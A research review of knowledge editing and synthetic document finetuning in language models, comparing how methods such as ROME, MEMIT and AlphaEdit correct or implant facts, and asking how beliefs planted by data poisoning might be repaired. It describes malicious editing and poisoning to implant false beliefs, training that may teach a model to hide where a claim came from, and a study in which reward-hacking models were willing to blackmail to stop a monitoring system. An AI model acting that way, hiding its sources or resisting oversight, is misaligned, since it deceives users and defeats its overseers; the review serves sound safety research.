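Editing a fact should also change the facts that depend on it, which researchers call a ripple effect. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark for this, RippleEdits, and found that prominent editing methods often fail to make these changes consistently. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the methods that changed the weights.

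RippleEdits has six kinds of test, including one that uses a different name for the same subject and one that checks unrelated facts about it. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), models do worst on the two kinds that combine the edited fact with another fact. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead describes the hardest kind as logical generalisation, in which the model has to apply a rule to the edited fact. All three kinds test consequences whose keys need not be similar to the edited fact's key.

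*MQuAKE* (2023) tested such combinations with multi-hop questions, which require two or more facts in succession. If an edit changes who leads a country, a two-hop question might ask where the country's leader was born. One part of the benchmark contains 1,868 real changes of this kind. Most of its questions have two hops, and 445 have three, according to *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025).

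In GPT-J, every method except fine-tuning was nearly perfect on the edited facts. But the edited models did significantly worse than the unedited model on multi-hop questions, and worse still when researchers inserted more edits together. Having the model write out its reasoning helped substantially. Similarly, the poisoned models in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments gave a false capital's currency far more often when they had to name the capital first. Edited and poisoned facts may therefore share the limitation that a model can state them but does not reliably use them unless it writes them down first.

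*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) compares ripple effects with the similarity between the gradients of the edited fact and a related fact. This similarity depends on the inner product in the SFT formula. Similarity can also make an edit spread too widely. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted side effects to facts being close together in the model's internal space, even if people would see them as unrelated.

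More recent work still finds this weakness. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) derived related questions from logical rules and found that editing was significantly less effective on those questions than on the edited facts.

### Errors that models really make

Many knowledge-editing benchmarks include questions that the model already answered correctly before editing. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that an unedited Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters correctly answered 37 to 61 per cent of the questions in three popular datasets. High scores after editing therefore exaggerated how many errors the methods had corrected.

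To measure correction properly, HalluEditBench tests editing methods only on questions a model already gets wrong. It draws on 143,557 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and excludes those with more than one right answer. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions based on the remaining facts, and each made more than 12,000 errors. The benchmark uses a sample of about 2,000 to test seven methods. Every model therefore has an efficacy score of zero before editing.

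ROME corrected more errors than MEMIT, and both did better than FT-M, a form of fine-tuning restricted to one layer. FT-M corrected about 60 per cent of the errors in two of the models, although it had scored almost 100 per cent on the older datasets. The two most successful methods left the original weights unchanged. One put the correct fact in the prompt, and the other, GRACE, stored corrections in a separate memory.

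On other measures, the methods that changed weights did worse:

- Rewordings: editing improved the answers only slightly and sometimes made them worse.
- Multi-hop questions: most methods scored below the unedited model.
- Other facts about the same subject: on Llama 3 and Mistral, every method that changed weights except FT-M left fewer than 40 per cent of answers the same.

The last result is consistent with ROME's high locality score on CounterFact because the two benchmarks test different facts. CounterFact tests facts about similar subjects, such as Millikan after an edit to Curie, while HalluEditBench tests other facts about the edited subject, such as who runs OpenAI after an edit to the name of its chief scientist. ROME's key mainly identifies the subject, so both questions about OpenAI are likely to have similar keys. An edit to the size of Texas could similarly disturb the model's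 answers about the state's population.

Huang and colleagues also challenged the edited models over ten turns, for example by telling them that their answer was wrong. On Llama 2, every method's score fell sharply. On Llama 3 and Mistral, scores stayed almost steady for facts edited with ROME or MEMIT, but not for corrections placed in the prompt or stored in GRACE's memory. This is encouraging for weight editing, but the score counts how often the model answers "yes", so a model that tends to agree could score well even if it didn't reliably retain the fact.

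The unedited models did make these errors, but the errors may not have reflected stable beliefs, because the models answered some of the same questions correctly when Huang and colleagues reworded them. An implanted belief might be harder to correct.

### Answers that the model writes by itself

Many of the high scores for editing also depend on how researchers check the answer. They often use teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct answer up to each token and has to predict only the next one. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model gets the first name wrong, the test supplies "Wilhelm" anyway, so the mistake cannot affect the following words. The test also stops at the end of the correct answer and ignores anything the model would have added.

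Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested edited models without this help. They built QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three widely used question-answering datasets, and edited only facts that a model had got wrong. The edited model then wrote its own answer and decided when to stop, and another language model judged whether the answer was correct.

On Llama 2, the six methods had an average success rate of 38.5 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent in the usual tests. Two methods that store new facts in additional components lowered this average considerably. ROME corrected 58.5 per cent of the errors in Llama 2, 55.5 per cent in Mistral and 69.1 per cent in Llama 3. When the questions were reworded, it corrected 41 to 57 per cent. MEMIT's results were similar, while MEND corrected only 33.3 per cent of Llama 2's errors.

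Yang and colleagues also tested Llama 3 on 3,000 questions, changing the test one step at a time. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Add ordinary instructions to the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Let the model write its own answer | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| Judge the whole answer, not the share of matching tokens | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
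| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

Letting the model decide when to end its answer caused the largest drop in performance for all three methods. An edited model often gave the correct answer, then repeated it or added something false. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one model answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Such a model has learned to produce the right words but may not have a coherent belief.

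Adding instructions hurt GRACE most, cutting its score from 99.8 to 41.2 per cent even under teacher forcing. HalluEditBench measured efficacy with the same questions it had used to find the errors, which may partly explain why GRACE came first there and last on QAEdit.

Stricter testing has since become more common, but it is not universal. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) tests ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND by having models of up to 14 billion parameters write their own answers. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) still scores edits under teacher forcing. These tests use models far smaller than the leading commercial systems of 2026, and it is unclear how well the results apply to those systems.

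### An old answer that returns

An edited model may give the new answer to a plain question but return to the old one when the context changes. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) calls this superficial editing. The study used ROME to replace facts that a model could already recall, then asked about them with added material in the prompt, such as text from Wikipedia. It collected the cases in which the original answer came back, and found further cases with MEMIT and MEND.

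The study shows that an edit can leave the old fact accessible, even without later training that might weaken the edit. If the edit were meant to correct a false claim planted about California, for example, a user could bring the claim back by pasting in an article about the state. The study does not show how common such failures are, because it selected for them.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that the goal of editing makes such failures likely. Editing methods search for the smallest change to a model that produces the desired output. Adversarial attacks similarly search for tiny changes to an input that force a mistake, and they often succeed by exploiting shortcuts unrelated to meaning. If a shortcut to the word "Texas" is easier to find, an edit can meet its objective without changing how the model represents Texas.

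The argument gives a reason to test edited facts in tasks and contexts unlike those used to make the edit, as Slocum and colleagues' study of belief depth does with AlphaEdit. It does not prove that every edit is superficial. ROME's success on rewordings in CounterFact would be surprising if ROME only memorised one sentence.

### Damage from many edits

A poisoned dataset may contain dozens of false claims, and developers would probably discover them at different times, so they would need to edit the same model repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this by making up to 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, one after another. With both ROME and MEMIT, more and more answers about similar subjects changed as the edits accumulated. The model also forgot earlier edits, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT. A single edit could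 sometimes disable the model, though this was less likely with MEMIT.

Yang and colleagues made 1,000 sequential edits and had the models write their own answers. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT gave the intended answer at most 0.2 per cent of the time, and those edited with MEND never did. FT-M averaged 40.5 per cent across the three models, but it left few unrelated answers unchanged.

MEMIT worked best when all the edits went in as one batch. Even so, no method exceeded 30 per cent on 1,000 edits when Yang and colleagues tested different batch sizes. In a smaller test, MEMIT inserted five batches of 20 facts into Llama 3. The first batch worked well at first, but its success rate fell sharply as later batches went in. A developer using MEMIT should therefore collect the known false claims and correct them all at once.

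Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues designed for this problem. Fang's team made 2,000 sequential edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The first three columns of results come from CounterFact and the last from zsRE, an older set of factual questions.

| Method | Efficacy | Rewordings | Similar subjects | zsRE efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% | 37.0% |
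| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 2.0% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% | 34.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% | 94.5% |

AlphaEdit did far better than ROME or MEMIT, which scored not far above 50 per cent in the first three columns. A broken model that chose between the answers at random would score about 50 per cent, if Fang and colleagues scored CounterFact by comparing two probabilities, as Meng and colleagues did. On GPT-J, however, MEMIT reached 98.6 per cent efficacy after the same number of edits, so the damage from editing depends heavily on the model.

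AlphaEdit still had side effects, with the share of similar subjects that kept their original answers falling from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent. Existing tests may also miss some of the damage, because they check a fixed list of facts. *Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) slightly altered the model's internal representations of its input to explore knowledge that no benchmark question covers, and found changes caused by editing that the usual scores had missed. Adding a constraint on those changes preserved more of the model's other knowledge without making the edits less accurate.

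### Beliefs that came from poisoned training

No published study seems to have used knowledge editing to remove a false belief that came from poisoned training, although a limited search could have missed one. CounterFact tests edits that replace a model's correct answers with false ones. HalluEditBench and QAEdit test corrections of ordinary errors, whose origins are unknown. Tian and Rizoiu corrected poisoned models, but they used further training rather than editing. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes editing both as a way to insert backdoors and as a defence, but its main defensive example reduces toxic output rather than correcting facts.

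Existing results suggest that editing could change a poisoned model's direct answer. ROME can override true facts that a model learned from many pre-training documents, and a planted falsehood is not necessarily stored more firmly than those facts. ROME also forces the matrix to give the new value for the chosen key, however strongly the model favoured the old answer. This is an advantage over preference training, which works poorly when the model almost never gives the true answer.

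But poisoning can teach a model the same false belief in many ways. Zhang and colleagues planted each of their claims with 40 differently worded questions, and the false areas of Texas and California could appear in documents about farming, population density or road networks. Editing the sentence that compares the two states would not necessarily change what the model says in those other contexts. The developer would need a separate edit for each false area and for each direction in which the model might recall it. A false story such as the one about the bushfire arrests would be even harder to correct, because part of the error was in how it linked a number to a legal accusation.

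Tian and Rizoiu's experiment would be a good place to test editing. An engineer could edit the 11 false capitals in the poisoned models, make equivalent edits to the clean ones, and compare both in the guessing game. If editing restored the capitals without destroying the models' ability to play, it would have a clear advantage over retraining. HalluEditBench's results on multi-hop questions are a reason to doubt that editing would do this, but the models it tested had not been poisoned.

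## Editing and document training compared on depth of belief

Slocum and colleagues measured how much an inserted claim behaves like something the model learned in pre-training, whereas most tests of knowledge editing check whether the edited model gives the right answer. They inserted the same claims into the same model by prompting, by editing the weights with AlphaEdit, and by training on generated documents. Document training produced much deeper beliefs than AlphaEdit. But all the claims were false and the model had not been poisoned beforehand, so the result is only indirect evidence about repairing a poisoned model.

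### Three ways to insert the same story

In the document method, called synthetic document finetuning (SDF), a language model writes thousands of texts that take a claim for granted, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers. The target model then trains on them as it would on pre-training text. Rowan Wang and others published the pipeline behind this version of SDF on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in April 2025.

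Slocum and colleagues used 24 claims, which they sorted by how strongly each conflicted with what the model already knew.

| Grade | Claims | Example | What the model already knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science or history that contradicts the claim |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts the claim on inspection |
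| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing that contradicts the claim |

One of the egregious claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The claim that California is larger than Texas would probably also count as egregious for a model that had learned the states' true areas.

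Each claim came with a story of one or more paragraphs that gave background and consequences. In the cake story, for example, the bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. Such detail settles questions that a bare claim leaves open, such as whether the length of the year would change if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

For the prompting method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation) for each claim, and the researchers kept the most convincing one.

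For AlphaEdit, the researchers turned each clause of the story into a separate statement, which another Claude model rewrote as a single edit. The cake claim is easy to express this way, since the edit only changes the ending of "The optimal temperature for cake baking is" from 350°F to 450°F. The Kansas story was harder because "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" gives the model too little context to connect the edit with the rest of the story. But a longer sentence makes the edit less precise, because AlphaEdit takes its key from the last token of the subject, where the network's activity also reflects all the preceding words. Short subjects and endings placed close together worked best. Making many differently worded edits for each statement did not consistently improve the results.

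For SDF, the researchers generated 40,000 documents per claim, averaging about 500 tokens each, for roughly $80. They added 40,000 ordinary web documents and began each synthetic document with a short marker that the model was not trained to predict. Without these precautions, the model tended to mention the claim in unrelated conversations. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model with 70 billion parameters, on one claim each. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed.

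### Using the claim without a reminder

In one test, the model had to complete a practical task that depended on the claim, such as writing software for a smart oven or a web page with a cake recipe. In another, it answered questions about the claim's consequences, such as which heat-safety rules a commercial bakery needs. In the last, it made Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from guessed quantities. For example, Slocum and colleagues asked it to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each response fitted the false story or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

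Both prompting and SDF led the model to use the claims in all three tests, although less reliably for egregious claims in practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed to do this. The SDF model with the cake claim used 450°F in its reasoning, including in a Fermi estimate, even though the claim is in the category that is hardest to implant.

In the transcripts, for example, AlphaEdit failed on a subtle claim about an invented psychological theory of why financial traders favour certain prices. When a user asked whether a finance degree should require more courses in psychology and neuroscience, the SDF model recommended them and cited the invented research. The AlphaEdit model listed arguments on both sides and never mentioned the theory. Most methods in HalluEditBench had a similar weakness on multi-hop questions.

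The scoring may have favoured SDF, because SDF makes models more likely to mention the implanted claim. On questions about consequences, the judge's instructions treated an answer that didn't mention the false claim as a sign that the model believed the truth. Even with the web documents and the marker, SDF models raised the implanted subject somewhat more often than the original model did. This difference probably explains only a small part of SDF's lead, since those precautions greatly reduced unprompted mentions but had little effect on the measured strength of belief.

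Slocum and colleagues also used AlphaEdit to insert a connected story, although it was designed to change facts such as a capital city. They tried several versions and reported the best, but tested only one leading editing method. Their results are more relevant to a false story like the one about the bushfire arrests than to an isolated error.

### Scrutiny, argument and longer reasoning

A model might use a claim in a recipe and still abandon it when asked to think carefully. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Belief fell only slightly in the SDF models but substantially in the prompted ones. When asked about Kansas, the SDF model still said that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 per cent, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models correctly said that voters had rejected it.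 The warning may have had little to do with the AlphaEdit model's answer, because the edits often failed to produce a coherent belief.

In another test, the models had to find errors in a passage that asserted the false claim. SDF models usually missed the false claim unless it was among the least plausible. The model with the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

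In the debate test, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the false claim over four turns. SDF models were usually graded as holding their position, and they often argued back with details from the invented story. Prompted models often abandoned the claim.

Evidence reduced the SDF models' belief in the implanted claims more than argument did. Their belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth. But for most kinds of claim, the original model abandoned its true belief to a similar extent when search results supported a false one. The drop in the SDF models' belief is therefore better evidence that Llama readily accepts authoritative text than that the SDF models held the implanted claims weakly.

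Role-play could also explain good scores, so the researchers told the original model to pretend that a claim was true, and it passed many of the simpler tests. They then tested both models in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. For subtle claims and events before the cutoff, the role-playing model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model did. Role-play could be expected to stop when a false answer would do harm, so this difference is good evidence that SDF does more than teach a role.

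Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers used SDF to implant six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. They varied the length of its reasoning in four ways, up to about 1,200 tokens, and each time asked it to think critically and look for contradictions. None of the four consistently reduced belief, and in at most 10 per cent of cases did the model reverse its position while reasoning. In one transcript about cakes, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training does not reward models for questioning their own deeply held beliefs, though future training might.

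### What the truth probes detect

Models can be trained to act as if a claim were true, so the researchers also looked at the models' internal activity. They trained a standard truth probe on 200 true and false statements that assigned descriptions to categories. For example, a statement that put a description of a Colombian airline under "plant" instead of "company" would be false. They then applied the probe to statements about the implanted claims. An implanted belief counted as present only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. For cakes, it would have to classify 450°F as true and 350°F as false.

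SDF passed this test for most claims, but not the most egregious ones. Prompting also passed, even though prompted models readily dropped their claims under scrutiny. The standard probe therefore seems to detect what a model currently treats as true, which may not be a lasting belief.

The adversarial probe was a stricter test. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also included 20 facts the model already knew. They trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every subject. If the probe could identify an implanted falsehood it had not trained on, the model must have represented that claim differently from real knowledge.

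The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed only the most plausible claims implanted by SDF, including all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. SDF can therefore make a false claim resemble ordinary knowledge under this kind of probe, but only when the claim does not conflict much with the model's existing knowledge.

However, the probe may be detecting something other than disbelief. The researchers broke the probe down into simpler features of the network's activity. Some features responded to falsehoods, conspiracy theories or hypothetical situations, but others responded to whatever is normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may have learned to identify implanted claims as surprising. Models could even reveal their implanted beliefs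 when a user asked whether they had any surprising ones.

The implanted true facts were meant to prevent this kind of mistake, because a probe that only recognised synthetic training text would misclassify them. But documents about true facts may have been less likely to present them as surprising. If so, the control would not fully rule out this explanation.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

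Prompting takes much less compute than SDF, which needs a new training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make prompted beliefs deeper. They generated about 10,000 false claims and wrote documents that took each one for granted. They then trained on each document after a prompt that stated its claim inside a special tag, aiming for one model that would believe any claim placed in the tag.

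The experiment tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on claims it had not seen in training. A response counted as a success only if the model acted on the claim and did not mention the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9 per cent in the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after 10,000.

On questions about consequences and on Fermi estimates, the prompted model came close to models trained with SDF on a single claim, except for events after the knowledge cutoff. The single-claim SDF models held their beliefs better when a user challenged their answers, so putting a claim in the weights still had an advantage over putting it in the prompt.

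An additional stage of reinforcement learning penalised the model for mentioning the tag. This raised the scores, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that it also made the scores harder to trust, because the model might have learned to hide where a claim came from without believing it more strongly. The same problem would arise if a developer trained a repaired model on the questions used to check the repair.

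They therefore also looked for hidden doubt with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activity in the middle of the network into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. They measured how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" appeared in the lens's output. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false claim. After SDF, they were still prominent for other false claims, but not for the one the model had been trained on.

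Unlike the adversarial probe, the lens could not have learned the quirks of the synthetic documents, because Sutradhar and Roger fitted it to the original model using general text. This strengthens the case that SDF models do not internally represent their implanted claims as false. The evidence is limited because a model could disbelieve a claim without representing that disbelief through these particular words.

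### From installing a falsehood to replacing one

Slocum and colleagues did not try to remove a belief, but a developer could use their method, SDF, for repair by generating documents that take the true areas of Texas and California for granted. This targeted correction would probably change more of the model's behaviour than a set of AlphaEdit edits, because SDF replaced true beliefs about Kansas and concrete with false ones that the model then used in other tasks, and AlphaEdit did not. However, these experiments tested neither method on a model with a belief from poisoned training.

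Variety in SDF's training documents mattered most for deep beliefs, which is useful to know when designing such a correction. When the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but replaced them with paraphrases of a single story, models answered direct questions about equally well but used the claim much less in other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models had a similar problem, since they named the right capitals but could no longer use them in the guessing game. The correction data consisted of short statements about capitals, and more varied documents might have worked better. Nobody has tested this, however, and variety would not necessarily prevent the damage that made those models' answers almost random.

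Revising the documents to agree more closely with the story, or to support it more clearly, also strengthened the belief considerably. Making them look more realistic or attributing their claims to more credible sources had little effect. The effect of consistency fits Ye and colleagues' finding that contradictory passages push the weights in opposing directions.

Models usually came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, but implausible claims needed more. One such claim was that programmers commonly use a comment telling reviewers to ignore the code below it. On open-ended questions, the rate of belief in this claim was 80 per cent after training on 40,000 distinct documents, but 50 per cent after training on 2,000 distinct documents repeated many times. For more plausible claims, repetition did not reduce belief.

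On most measures, the probability that the original model assigned to a false answer explained about 60 per cent of the variation in how well SDF implanted the claims. If the same holds for repair, a correction will be harder when poisoning has made the model assign the truth a low probability. But the truth about Texas agrees with everything else the model has learned about the two states, which should make it easier to implant than a falsehood.

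Slocum and colleagues added a notice to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily recognised that they were false, but training had apparently implanted the claims anyway.

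This means that labelling suspect pages as false is a poor substitute for removing them from the training data. It also suggests caution about correcting a belief with articles that repeat the false claim to debunk it. Such articles may have a different effect, because a good fact-check denies the claim throughout, while the labelled documents went on to assert it. Documents that give the correct area of Texas and never mention the wrong one would avoid this risk.

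SDF also has side effects. Sutradhar and Roger found that SDF on a single false claim made models worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a non-existent river. The models' scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage. They also cite Højmark and Scheurer, who wrote in practitioners' notes on the forum LessWrong in May 2026 that SDF can degrade a model in ways unrelated to the implanted claim. Documents that teach the truth might do less harm, but only if the model that writes them doesn't fill them with invented experts and institutions.

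Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in six claims implanted by SDF stayed level or grew stronger with model size. The method also worked well on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which the researchers trained on generated conversations because the available interface did not accept plain documents. The missing repair experiment should therefore be possible on models larger than those in most poisoning studies.

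### When later training builds on the belief

These experiments applied pressure through prompts and kept the weights fixed during testing. A belief might also affect what a model learns from later training. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* using reward hacking, the kind of cheating described in Hu and colleagues' documents.

Earlier research found that a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks (reward hacking) can become harmful in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case is a simple way to keep the harmful behaviour from spreading, though the model still learns to cheat. If SDF could make a model believe beforehand that reward hacking is acceptable, it might provide the same protection without special prompts.

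Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses. This was about ten times as much synthetic text as the study with the cake claim used. The model then passed behavioural tests of belief adapted from that study. It kept its favourable view of reward hacking in a debate and judged its own cheating more positively than the original model did.

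They then used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which rewarded the model for cheating. Afterwards, they scored the model on ten measures of misalignment, including whether it would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being installed. Without SDF or a special prompt, the models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs. The SDF models scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs, so the documents made the problem worse. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable kept its score close to that of models that had never learned to cheat.

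Part of the difference existed before the reinforcement learning, since SDF alone had made the model more willing to interfere with the monitoring system. But the SDF models still scored higher with that measure left out. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between reward hacking and bad behaviour, despite presenting reward hacking favourably.

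SDF can also change the effect of later training. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 19,000 documents saying that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences. Without SDF, the model did not strongly associate the two, and learning to cheat did not change its moral reasoning. After SDF, learning to cheat made the model significantly more likely to justify its choices by their consequences. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can create a new association that later training builds on, but does not easily override an old one.

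Jose and Stastny's result is the most serious challenge to using belief tests as evidence of a successful repair. Correcting a poisoned model means overriding something it has learned, and the corrected model could pass every test about Texas while the old belief still influenced what it learned next. But whether reward hacking is acceptable is partly a question of values, and pre-training text connects cheating with bad character in many ways. A planted claim about the size of California would have far fewer connections and might be easier to override. Jose and Stastny also studied only one model and one training environment, and they acknowledge that reward hacking may be an unusual case.

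A similar experiment could test factual repairs directly. Researchers would correct a poisoned model's belief about Texas, train it on new material that it would interpret differently depending on which belief it held, and compare what it learned with what a clean model learned.

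## Whether edits survive later training

After a developer corrects a model, the company usually keeps training it, and people who download an open model often fine-tune it. A developer who edited a model to say that Texas is larger than California would want the edit to survive this later training. But someone else could use the same methods to implant the false claim that California is larger, and then users would want later training to remove it.

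In *Position*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that malicious editing is a serious and neglected risk because the methods need little computing power, are effective and are hard to notice, and because anyone can upload an altered model to a public site without verification. A maliciously edited fact is an implanted false belief, so fine-tuning an edited model tests whether training that never mentions a false claim can remove it.

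### Measuring the loss of edits

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, studied 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. The models were GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers used MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND to make 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits from zsRE or CounterFact. They then fine-tuned the edited models, mostly on eight sets of common-sense reasoning questions unrelated to the edits.

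They compared full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, with LoRA and with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

An overall success rate can hide changes in individual edits, so Cheng and colleagues introduced the edit flip ratio, the share of initially successful edits that fail after fine-tuning. Suppose 90 of 100 edits work before fine-tuning. Afterwards, 18 of those 90 fail, but 4 of the other 10 start to work. The flip ratio is 18/90, or 20 per cent, although the success rate has fallen by only 14 points, from 90 to 76 per cent.

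Failed edits sometimes started to work after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to conflicts within a batch, where one edit suppresses the answer that another needs. If fine-tuning removes the first edit, the second can take effect.

The published flip ratios are hard to reconcile with the success rates. The highest ratio for GPT-J on zsRE is 25.27 per cent, after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits followed by LoRA fine-tuning. Losing that share of the working edits could lower the success rate by at most 23 points, but it fell by 40. On CounterFact, the ratio for 10,000 MEMIT edits is 22.39 per cent, but the success rate fell by less than 5 points from 99.10 per cent. Fewer than 1 per cent of those edits had failed before fine-tuning, so new successes could not have made up the difference. The two measures probably use different criteria for success, so it is safer to compare success rates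 with one another.

### How much fine-tuning removed

The table shows success rates on zsRE for models with 1,000 edits. The study's labels for LoRA and DoRA are inconsistent between tables, but the two methods have similar results here.

| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.10% | 84.53% | 85.31% | 98.74% |
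| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.31% | 84.74% | 81.70% | 98.98% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.85% | 43.51% | 45.18% | 81.22% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.13% | 54.52% | 55.11% | 24.74% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.38% | 46.52% | 46.00% | 10.22% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.23% | 50.45% | 51.53% | 24.36% |

Full fine-tuning removed almost none of the edits from GPT-J but most of those from Llama 2. Cheng and colleagues speculate that GPT-J is more stable because its feed-forward matrices are larger. Fine-tuning therefore can't be counted on to remove a malicious edit or preserve a correction.

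Larger batches of edits were often more fragile. Fine-tuning with LoRA cut the success rate of MEMIT edits on GPT-J to 88.79 per cent with 100 edits and to 66.52 per cent with 10,000. The subject of the fine-tuning data may also affect how well edits survive. In five of six comparisons, edits did worse after training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require factual knowledge, than after training on common-sense questions. The largest gap was 14 points.

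Edits seemed to fade less on CounterFact, partly because it only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one, while zsRE requires it to be the model's most probable answer. An edit can fail this stricter test without the old answer returning. In one example, an edit had changed an engraver's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London".

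Cheng and colleagues attribute AlphaEdit's fragility to its writing edits in directions where the keys of existing facts have little component. Changes in those directions have little effect on the model's other answers, so the fine-tuning objective doesn't penalise them, and training can overwrite the edits.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Training mainly changes a matrix along directions that the training text uses, so the explanation holds only if the reasoning questions use directions that AlphaEdit's sample of Wikipedia facts barely uses. It also doesn't explain why AlphaEdit's edits lasted about as well as MEMIT's on GPT-J.

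More generally, fine-tuning seems to disrupt edits as a side effect of larger changes to the model's internal activity, without pushing the model back towards its old answers. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed this activity much more than editing did, across more layers and in a nearly unrelated direction. The edits that disappeared had also changed the activity less to begin with than those that survived.

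### Edited facts and pre-trained facts

Fine-tuning can also damage facts that a model learned in pre-training, so a fair test should include some of those facts. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) selected facts from CounterFact that a model already knew with some confidence. They replaced 50 with false versions and kept 100 others for comparison. Before fine-tuning, they removed training text that shared important words with the test facts.

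One of their experiments comes close to ordinary alignment training. They edited Llama 3 8B and then trained it with supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples from Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions and answers. The table shows how many facts of each kind the model still produced.

| Editing method | Edited facts retained | Pre-trained facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
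| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

The percentages are rough because only 50 facts were edited, but the gap for ROME is much too large to be chance. Every edited fact was false, so SFT removed more than 60 per cent of the false beliefs that ROME had implanted, although the training data didn't mention them. However, many of the false beliefs that Zhang and colleagues planted during pre-training survived both SFT and DPO. Whether ordinary alignment training removes a false belief may therefore depend on how the model acquired it.

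Wen and Zhang suggest that pre-training presents a fact in many phrasings and spreads it across the network, while an edit usually relies on one phrasing and a few layers. This would fit Slocum and colleagues' finding that varied documents implant deeper beliefs than paraphrases of a single story. MALMEN is an exception. It also changes only a few layers, but its edits lasted as well as pre-trained facts in this experiment.

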